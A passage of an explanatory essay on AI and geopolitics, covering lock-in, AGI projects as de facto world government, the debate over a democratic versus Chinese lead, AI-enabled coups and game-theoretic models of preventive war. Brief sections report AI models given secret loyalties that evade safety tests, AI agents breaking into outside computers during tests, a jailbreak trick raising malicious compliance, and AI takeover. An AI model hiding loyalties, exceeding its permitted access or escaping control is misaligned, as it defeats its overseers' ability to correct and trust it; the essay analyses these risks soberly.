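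The allocation of space is one choice that could last. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and robots to build an industrial base. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. A first-come rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. These scenarios assume technology that does not exist, and it is a guess that star systems would be easier to defend. A contest nearer to Earth is easier to picture. A Forethought podcast discusses whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that capacity to keep rivals out of space.

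Agreements could last in a similar way. Countries have always been able to break treaties, but two governments could build their military and police AI to obey a treaty and let each other check that they had done so. Such a treaty might bind them even after both came to regret it. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) therefore recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years because he thought one generation had no right to bind the next.

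But waiting too long would rule out deals that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries that each fear losing might promise to share the gains, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore supports some early deals, with a cap on how much of the future anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

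### The first AGI project as a world government

The design of the first global institutions may matter most of all. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note labelled as work in progress, explains how these institutions might emerge without anyone planning them. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then gives the project overwhelming power, the board will be in charge of the world, and it alone will decide whether to hand power back.

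A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government can watch it and take control by force. A government's project is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A project run by several governments would be even harder to stop, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer powerful countries outside.

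Forethought nonetheless prefers a project run by several democracies, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. This makes a dictatorship within the project less likely, but weakens the outside powers that could check the project. Countries left out might be frightened enough to steal the AI or attack, so Forethought wants them to receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

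It also recommends fixed, weighted votes. If each person had a vote, a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. If each country had one, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights could become unfair as populations changed, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started to renegotiate them after five years, and permanent agreements were in force four years later. But Intelsat's members had governments and armies that did not depend on it, whereas a project with overwhelming power could ignore its expiry date.

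Forethought is tentative about these recommendations. It also concedes that bottlenecks might slow AI progress and let competitors catch up, in which case the first project would not become any kind of government.

### What has survived the end of dominance

Around 1920, the British Empire ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people. By 1970 nearly all of that rule had ended, but English remained the main language of international business and science, and courts from Nigeria to Australia still used the common law. Languages persist because each person gains from using the one that others already know, so English could remain widespread without British power. It did benefit from American power, which British settlement had helped create.

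Some of Britain's legacy was harmful. In 1860, Britain gave India a penal code that Indian courts applied to sex between men. England and Wales legalised such sex in 1967, but India did so only in 2018, and some other former colonies still have similar laws. A law can therefore outlast the empire that imposed it, even after the imposing country has abandoned it at home. The Indian law was not locked in, however, because Indian judges could strike it down.

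The order that the victors of the Second World War created is a better example of deliberate design. The United Nations Charter gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. Amending the Charter also requires the consent of all five, so Britain and France have kept their seats and vetoes long after losing their empires, although this has not kept them dominant. By contrast, the system of fixed exchange rates agreed in 1944 depended on the United States exchanging dollars for gold, and it collapsed in the early 1970s when the United States stopped.

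MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States built superintelligence first and founded AI-enforced institutions on those values, the Constitution's framers would have shaped the distant future. But the original Constitution also protected slavery, which Americans abolished only after a civil war. If the framers had been able to enforce their wishes with AI, slavery might have lasted too.

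Suppose one country dominates the world through AI for ten years, and then its rivals catch up. If it spends the decade getting rich and selling its technology, its language and technical standards may persist for a long time, as Britain's did, while others gradually change them. If it writes global rules that nobody can amend without its consent, it may keep a privileged position for generations, though angry rivals could leave the institutions or ignore them. If it binds everyone's armed forces to an AI-enforced treaty or sends out spacecraft that nobody can overtake, its choices could last far longer, because its dominance would end too late for anyone to undo them. Ten years is therefore enough to fix the long-run future only if the country can create something that defends itself, which present technology cannot do.

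### A small chance of a very long effect

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill judges the long-term value of an event by multiplying three things: significance, or how much better or worse the resulting change makes the world at any one time; persistence, or how long the change lasts; and contingency, or how far the change depended on the event. Persistence can matter most. A reform that is certain to improve the world by one unit a year for a century is worth 100 units, while a one-in-a-million chance of the same yearly improvement for a billion years is worth 1,000 in expectation.

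This reasoning makes tiny probabilities extremely important. If the chance in the example is one in a billion, the action is worth one unit. Nobody can reliably tell the two chances apart. But people can take AI seriously without relying on such numbers. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* notes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might justify concern about the largest risks.

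Many people object that the effects of present actions will fade. If something has a 1 percent chance of undoing an effect each year, the effect will last 100 years on average and has only about a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 1,000. Competition is one likely reason that effects get undone. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that nobody chose the rise of agriculture, which happened because of competitive pressure. He thinks only a world government, strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could stop such pressure from deciding the future. If a country dominated for a while and then returned to ordinary rivalry, competition would probably undo its plans.

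MacAskill answers that AI could make the yearly risk that an effect ends much smaller. If someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this risk is one in a million and a 99 percent chance that it is 1 percent, they should expect the effect to last about 10,100 years on average (0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 100). Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely case in which the risk is one in a million. The objection therefore shows that most effects will fade, but it defeats the expected-value argument only if people can almost completely rule out lock-in.

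It is harder to know whether a lasting effect would be good. If an action has a 51 percent chance of improving the long-run future and a 49 percent chance of making it equally worse, its expected value is only 2 percent of the amount at stake. Someone with no idea which is more likely should treat the expected value as zero. MacAskill replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already make this kind of judgement. AI that disempowered humans would probably build its own civilisation, so to think a takeover would be bad in the long run, they have to believe that a civilisation run by humans would be better. But it may be much easier to compare humans with a hostile AI than to compare two human governments. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* predicts that many of MacAskill's proposals will have little or no effect, but that they will help on average.

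Attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could also cause one. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries debating what a good future is before making irreversible choices, and he accepts that this would require some institutions that hold back competition. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to restrain competition could impose its own values permanently. MacAskill's advice to keep institutions temporary reduces this danger only if someone can make the authority step down.

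The argument can also be used to excuse recklessness. A government that believes victory would determine the next billion years may think winning is worth almost any risk. But losing control of AI could be just as permanent. Suppose a government thinks that careful development carries a 5 percent risk of humans losing control, and that it and its rival are equally likely to win if humans keep control. Racing would raise the risk to 15 percent, and the government's chance of winning if humans keep control to 60 percent. If the government values its own victory at 100 and losing control at 0, racing has the higher expected value only if it values its rival's victory below about 26.

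If it also values its rival's victory at 0, racing is better, by 51 to 47.5, but if it values that victory at 50, caution is better, by about 71 to 68. The two options are equal when the rival's victory is worth about 26. Multiplying every value by a trillion, to reflect a very long future, would not change which option is better, so the case for racing depends on the probabilities and on how much worse the rival's victory would be.

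## Whether it matters which country leads

How much a government should risk to stay ahead depends on how much worse its rival's victory would be. Many Americans who want their country to lead in AI think a rival's victory would be far worse, because they expect a democracy to use overwhelming power better than a dictatorship would. They assume that a country's political system shapes how it uses power, that a dominant democracy would restrain itself, and that the alternative to a democratic lead is worse. Mateusz, writing about AI arms races for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that advocates of racing usually take the benefits of American dominance for granted. The best-known advocates do give some reasons, though, and China's leaders have publicly set out a different view.

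### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, fears that AI will free dictators from relying on police and soldiers who might refuse their orders. He describes armed drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, and chatbots that could shape a user's opinions over years. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger because it combines strength in AI, autocratic rule and an existing high-tech surveillance state. Anthropic, the company he heads, cites Xinjiang, where the security services already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring for repression. It adds that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent.

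In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner defends the second premise by saying that he does not know which values are right, and therefore trusts a system in which people can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could lock in errors that a dominant democracy could discover and correct. He also expects the United States, once it is clearly going to win, to promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He does not explain what would make the United States keep its promises after winning.

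Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which the coalition would gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He developed the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries with less in common with the founders could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually would.

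To support the third premise, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls, its lead is growing, and democracies write the rules for AI. China cannot match them, which gives it a reason to cooperate on safety. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China puts them to use faster. Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries, giving the Chinese government influence over those markets. Chinese hackers also get into critical infrastructure around the world.

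China does not dominate the world in this second scenario, so Anthropic is comparing an American-led order with a close contest, which is a weaker contrast than one with Chinese rule. The comparison also leaves out a future in which the leading democracy abuses its position. Amodei argues that even a balance of power could leave autocracies free to repress their own people. But a government can watch its own citizens without the world's best AI, so an American lead would protect people in China only if it also stopped their government from using the AI it already has.

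### China's stated position

Chinese leaders say that no country should dominate AI. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should drive "shared prosperity and common security". He called for open-source AI and wider sharing of the technology. He also wanted laws, risk assessments, early-warning mechanisms and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). He said that countries should be free to build systems that suit their own societies, and that the United Nations should have a central role in making the rules.

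Xi also used the speech to criticize American policy. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) quotes him as opposing "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He warned of a "new historical injustice" if developing countries fell behind. According to Business Today, Xi said in Washington in September that the United States and China, as the leading AI powers, were responsible for keeping the technology under human control. He also urged the two countries not to treat their relationship as a zero-sum contest.

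China has created an institution to go with these principles. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global body for AI cooperation in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South (the world's developing countries). He promised them 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings.

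Xi's claim to be acting for developing countries has some basis. AI Central, in *China Plants The Flag*, counts ten African and twelve Asian states among WAICO's founders. It also cites a study that compared WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. Some of the founders are large democracies, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. But the 29 founders make up only 15 percent of the UN's 193 members. China's training offer is also small. If the places were divided equally among 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year.

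Outside observers see WAICO as a bid for influence. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* describes it as a parallel structure outside Western control and notes that no Western country joined. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape AI rules outside the United Nations system, although Xi had called for the UN to play a central part. The UN has been more welcoming. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has an incentive to report such praise.

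Chinese practice on safety lags behind Xi's speeches. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any results from safety tests. Xi's statements about human control fit Chinese practice better, because a government can keep AI under human control and still use it to censor its critics. China also has an interest in the openness it recommends, since it is behind in advanced chips and would gain from an end to export controls. Its current policy is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were ahead.

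### Conduct at home and abroad

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues against Amodei that a government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten other countries. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. In the paper's view, foreigners should ask whether a country is aggressive, and they can't tell that from its form of government alone.

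Some historical evidence supports the objection. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Mateusz also finds no stated Chinese intention to seek world domination through AI.

However, for most of that period China was much less able than the United States to fight far from home, so its restraint may partly reflect weakness. It also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking the island by force. Political scientists have found that established democracies almost never go to war with one another. Other democracies may therefore have less to fear if a democracy leads, but the finding does not cover countries that are not democracies. A government can also spread repression abroad without a war, for example by selling surveillance technology. A dominant country's political system probably does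 matter to other countries, but whether it is democratic or authoritarian is only a rough guide to how it would act.

### AI-enabled coups

Public opinion was part of the reason the United States showed restraint during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. It mattered because leaders needed the cooperation of millions of people to fight a war. AI might reduce the number of people a leader needs.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could allow a small group to seize power even in an established democracy. Today, coup plotters need soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed to take power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would not need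 their cooperation.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if a plot needs 100 officers and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 percent (0.95 to the power of 100). If AI reduces the number needed to three, the chance rises to about 86 percent. Real officers' choices are not independent, because they watch what their colleagues do, and a plot can often survive a few refusals. But replacing officers with AI still leaves fewer people who could stop the plot.

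Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI might enable a coup. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that safety tests fail to detect, and the model could pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup, spread propaganda and break into computer systems.

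Efforts to protect a national lead could make all three more likely. Secrecy helps keep technology from rivals, but also makes it harder for legislators, courts and journalists to notice a plot. If a government gathers the country's best researchers and chips into one project, fewer people at home will have AI good enough to resist whoever controls it. If the country is also far ahead of its rivals, other countries may be unable to resist either.

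Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI as the second-greatest threat, after the Chinese Communist Party. He notes that it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation in public places, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would forbid democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He also wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and suggests letting judges or a legal review panel switch such weapons off. He would give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

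Such rules could help if legislators passed them before the technology arrived and governments then obeyed them. There is probably still time to pass them, because armies today need people to repair vehicles, deliver fuel and guard buildings, and AI without capable robots cannot replace those workers.

The risk of a coup narrows the difference between the two possible leaders, because a country that is already a dictatorship has less to lose from one. Suppose a dominant democracy has a 30 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dominant dictatorship has a 10 percent chance of becoming a democracy. If the democracy leads instead of the dictatorship, the chance of ending up with a dictatorship falls from 90 percent to 30 percent. That is a large benefit, but smaller than the fall from 100 percent to zero that we would expect if neither country could change.

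### Companies that hold the lead

Private companies own the models that put the United States ahead. They also run many of the largest data centres and employ the people who best understand the technology. Amodei, who runs an AI company, includes such companies in his list of threats and says they could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of users. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and police, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious. But companies have acquired such powers before, including the British East India Company, which had its own army and came to rule much of India.

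An American lead is therefore democratic only if elected governments can control the companies. Amodei proposes that independent experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block any that pose an unacceptable risk. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls this an important argument from one of the industry's most prominent advocates of safety. But stronger government control could also make it easier for a head of state to misuse AI. Amodei responds that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control, so each needs checks on its power. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission, but he concedes that the industry should look for stronger arrangements.

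Critics doubt Amodei's motives. The Decoder reports accusations that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants. These ties do not prove him wrong about China, but they show how hard it is for a company to arm a democratic government while making sure the government does not use the technology against people at home.

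Some undemocratic countries host large data centres, often built by companies from democracies. Amodei thinks their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running there. He considers this a smaller danger than China because these governments would not be able to build better models with the data centres. Still, a lead held by American companies is not always under American control.

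### Countries that want no dominant power

People outside the United States and China may not want either to be in charge. Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The European Union has no model at the frontier, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of the people in a typical country trusted it to regulate AI well. A little over a third trusted the United States, and about a quarter trusted China. The survey was about regulation, so it is only weak evidence of whom people would want to lead.

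Amodei's coalition might appeal to such people more than American dominance would, because members would keep their sovereignty and share in the benefits. But he says the coalition should make it "less and less attractive to be outside it". A government that preferred to stay neutral could lose access to advanced chips, and might see this as coercion even if it had no sympathy for China.

A powerful democracy may also be unable to spread its values to countries that resist. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose lasting regimes of its choice in Vietnam and Afghanistan, despite being much stronger than its opponents. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference avoids this problem, but only by leaving the Chinese government free to keep repressing its own people. Advocates of a democratic lead have to choose between tolerating dictatorships and trying to change them from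 outside, which would require much more power and probably more violence.

### If nobody controls the AI

The argument for a democratic lead assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. If the builder cannot, and the AI pursues its own aims, then no country shapes the future and it hardly matters which one built the AI. The physicist Max Tegmark argues on these grounds in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is a mistake whatever one's political preferences. In a passage quoted by Mateusz, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes.

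Developers already have trouble controlling their AI systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. These break-ins fell far short of an AI takeover, but they involved leading laboratories in the United States, which is supposed to be the safer leader.

Which country leads could still matter if one were more careful than the other. Anthropic argues that American laboratories are more careful, citing a CAISI test in which a common trick for getting round safeguards led a DeepSeek model to comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that the Chinese model was easier for criminals to misuse, but much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model can refuse every malicious request and still pursue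 aims that its developers did not intend.

The possibility of losing control of AI makes it less important which country leads, but not irrelevant. If there is a 40 percent chance that humans lose control whichever country leads, the leader's political system matters only in the other 60 percent of cases. Someone who strongly prefers that a democracy lead could accept that figure and keep the preference. But the risk would rise if the effort to get ahead made developers less careful, and fall if a secure lead gave them time to be more careful. Mateusz adds that AI might be able to destabilise civilisation without being able to give any country reliable dominance. In that case, the countries in the race would be risking a catastrophe to pursue dominance that none of them could achieve.

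## Why a shift in power can lead to war

A government that expects its rival to win the race for AI could make a deal instead of fighting, and both sides would keep what a war would destroy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments that understand the harm war does sometimes fight anyway.

A shift in power is not enough to explain a war if it has already happened and both sides can see it, because both would still do better with a deal. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and A and B would lose a and b by fighting. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any deal in which A's share is between p − a and p + b. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting are 0.1, any share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If AI raised A's chance to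 80 percent, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9. B would get less than before, but it would still do better to concede than to fight.

Fearon's two main answers were that governments may know things they cannot convincingly tell each other, or may be unable to promise to keep a deal. He deliberately left out leaders who are irrational or who suffer none of the harm of war themselves, though such leaders have also started wars.

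### Private information

If A and B each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, and war still costs 0.1, each will insist on at least 0.6, and they cannot both have it. They could in principle compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength, and some strengths disappear when a government reveals them. If the United States proved to China that it had broken into a Chinese command network, Chinese engineers would find the flaw and fix it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces.

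Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would leave governments guessing about each other's abilities and intentions, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage objects that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Her proposal would also make the commitment problem worse by speeding up progress, although openness would help with the problem of private information.

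### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a peaceful deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. Suppose two countries dispute a prize that yields a benefit of 1 each year. They care less about later years, so each year's benefit counts 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. In total, the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Suppose a declining country can fight now, at a cost of 1, for a 50 percent chance of permanently winning a prize worth 10. War is then worth 4 to it (0.5 × 10 − 1). If it waits a year, its chance of winning will fall to 10 percent, and war will be worth nothing (0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0). From then on, the rising country can keep the entire prize, because the declining country would gain nothing by fighting for it. The most the rising country can offer to prevent war now is all of this year's prize, which is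 worth 1. Because that is less than 4, the declining country attacks.

Both countries would have preferred to share the prize equally forever, which would be worth 5 to each. If the war also leaves the rising country 1 worse off, fighting is worth only 4 to each. But a year later the rising country could get 8 by fighting (0.9 × 10 − 1), so it would no longer settle for 5. Even if it sincerely intends to keep its promise today, the declining country would be foolish to rely on it. This war can therefore happen even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

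The result changes if the decline is smaller or the war is more expensive:

| Cost of war | Chance of winning next year | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| 1 | 45% | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | 1 | Wait |

In the second row, war would still be worth 3.5 next year (0.45 × 10 − 1), so the rising country would have to keep offering at least that much. Peace can therefore be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. In the third row, war is so destructive that one year of the prize is better than fighting.

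### Large and fast shifts

Robert Powell generalised this reasoning in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising country cannot compensate the declining one in the meantime. In the example, with war costing 1, the declining country will tolerate a fall in its chance of winning from 50 to about 43 percent in one year, but no more. The same country could still fall from 50 to 10 percent without ever having a reason to attack if the decline were five points a year, because each year's concessions would cover that year's loss.

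Raising the cost of war from 1 to 3 has little effect on how much decline a country will tolerate before attacking. A higher cost makes fighting worse now, but also later, which weakens the declining country's future bargaining position. Once the cost reaches 4, no decline is large enough to justify an attack. Nuclear weapons probably put the cost of a war between the United States and China above any such threshold, as long as the stakes are ordinary.

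But the stakes might be unusually high. If the prize were worth 3 a year instead of 1, attacking, with losses of 5, would be worth 10 (0.5 × 30 − 5), compared with at most 3 for peace, so the declining country would attack after all. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war if it thought its country's survival depended on stopping a rival's AI.

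Powell takes the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that countries often become stronger because their governments invest in weapons. If a rival could see the investment and would attack because of it, the threat of attack would deter the government from investing, preventing both the shift and the war. In their account, preventive wars happen when investments are hard to observe, and can happen by mistake, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

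AI only partly fits this account. A rival cannot easily observe how capable a country's AI is, but governments also want AI for civilian uses, so they would give up much more by stopping AI development than by cancelling a missile. A threat that could deter a weapons programme might therefore fail to deter an AI programme, even if both sides could see that programme clearly.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

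A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent. A preventive attacker fears decline over months or years, while a pre-emptive attacker fears losing the advantage of striking first, perhaps within hours. China would be attacking preventively if it bombed American data centres to stop the United States from building AGI, and pre-emptively if it fired its missiles because it believed American AI was about to disable them.

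An article in Military Strategy Magazine traces the temptation to attack preventively back to the wars of ancient Greece. It finds that the temptation recurs when power is shifting, people fear the future, and influential figures warn of disaster unless someone acts. A preventive attack is much harder to justify than a pre-emptive one because the future threat is still only a possibility when the attack takes place.

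Governments therefore have a reason to blur the distinction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential enemies before they could attack, according to a RAND study of the policy. They presented the invasion of Iraq as pre-emption, although no Iraqi attack was imminent. A government can also try to provoke its rival into moving first. On one influential but disputed reading of 1914, German leaders wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger, but waited for Russia to mobilise so that Germany would appear to be defending itself.

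### Power transition theory and the Thucydides trap

The commitment problem is easily confused with power transition theory, an older idea that A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958). Organski thought peace was most secure when one country was far stronger than the rest. War becomes likely, he thought, when a rising country approaches the dominant country's strength and is dissatisfied with the rules that country has made. He expected the challenger to start the war. A commitment problem instead gives the declining country a reason to attack, and may do so even if its rival will never overtake it. A country whose chance of winning is about to fall from 90 to 60 percent would still be the stronger side, but it could lose a great deal by waiting.

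The political scientist Graham Allison popularised a related idea as the "Thucydides trap". Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that 12 ended in war. Many people have taken this as a warning about the United States and China.

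Critics object to how Allison chose his cases. Peaceful changes in relative power are easier to overlook than rivalries that ended in a great war, so his list may leave some out. If he missed 12 peaceful cases, the true rate of war would be 12 in 28, or 43 percent, instead of 12 in 16, or 75 percent. He also counts some wars that fit the pattern poorly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a far smaller economy and no prospect of overtaking it. Allison treats the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, but German leaders were at least as worried about the rise of Russia.

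Some countries also appear several times, so the 16 cases are not independent tests. Only two of the cases, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe, fall after 1945, and neither led to war between the rivals. Two cases are too few to show that nuclear weapons or modern institutions prevent such wars, but they are a reason not to assume that war is as likely now as it was in the sixteenth century. The historian Donald Kagan disputed even the original example, arguing that Athenian power was not growing in the years before the Peloponnesian War. Allison's list supports the claim that shifts in power can be dangerous, but it is little help in estimating how dangerous the next one will be.

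### How the theory applies to AGI

The most direct study of whether AI could cause a preventive war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They examine three scenarios in which progress towards AGI might lead to such a war, and conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one.

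A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists its four main variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes both war and extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

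The expected shift in power is the variable AI experts disagree about most. If AGI spreads slowly, the shift resembles the decline of five points a year. If AGI soon gives its first owner explosive growth and lasting, decisive military advantages, the shift is closer to the sudden fall from 50 to 10 percent. Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of war is highest when leaders expect the second outcome, whether or not they are right.

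An attack on an AI programme might also fail to stop it. Code can survive in many places, and the researchers can start again. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would be unreliable, and there is no obvious point at which an attack becomes necessary. A nuclear test shows that a country has the bomb, but AI capability usually improves through a series of releases, each of which may look too small to fight over.

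A country that already has AGI might be more likely to attack than one without it, partly because it could expect to lose less in a war. A country without AGI would have to risk nuclear war over a prediction about technology nobody has seen, while a country with AGI would know what it could do and might have new weapons that reduced its losses. In the worked example, if the leading country's losses from war fell from 5 to 1, it would go from having no reason to attack to having a strong one. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on AGI quickly producing weapons that work against a nuclear power, which is far from certain.

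### Beliefs about AGI

Leaders may consider attacking even if they are not sure that a rival will become dominant. In the example where war costs 1, suppose the fall to 10 percent is only a possibility, and the balance will otherwise stay as it is. The declining country will attack if it thinks the chance of the fall is more than about one in six. At exactly one in six, peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (5/6) × 4 = 4, the same as war.

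Patell and Guest identify three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival would attack if it put the danger of all three above one in six. If it gave each a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the danger at 12.5 percent and wait. At 60 percent each, it would put the danger at 21.6 percent and attack. A war between nuclear powers would be much worse than this example assumes, so one in six is not an estimate of the real threshold, but the calculation shows how modest changes in several beliefs can change a decision.

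The United States might want to convince its rivals that it would not abuse an advantage, so that they do not attack before it gains one. In Patell and Guest's game-theoretic model, the United States promises restraint and accepts a penalty for breaking the promise. Its rival then decides whether to attack, without knowing whether the American government is aggressive or peaceful. If there is no attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. The promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as what that government would gain from dominance. Otherwise, the government can promise the same thing as a peaceful one, wait until it is strong enough, and break its promise.

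It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make a dominant country keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation. Even a huge sum held as a guarantee could become trivial after explosive growth. Governments also change, so China can infer little about the next president from a sincere promise by the current one. Patell and Guest still think reassurance could work while rivals remain unsure, because it only has to reduce their fear below the level at which they would attack. If rivals expect to catch up eventually, the reassurance only has to last until they do.

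People who advise governments face a dilemma, because leaders' beliefs about AI can affect the risk of war. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to use force. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but more likely to ignore the danger of losing control of AI. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, since they might learn the same things suddenly during a crisis.

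Estimates of the risk vary widely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end. They place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect states to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, at the high end. According to a RAND newsletter, Burdette and three colleagues later described preventive war as one of six ways AI could cause a major war. Judging by their article's title, they think AI probably won't cause one.

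### Attacks on nuclear programmes

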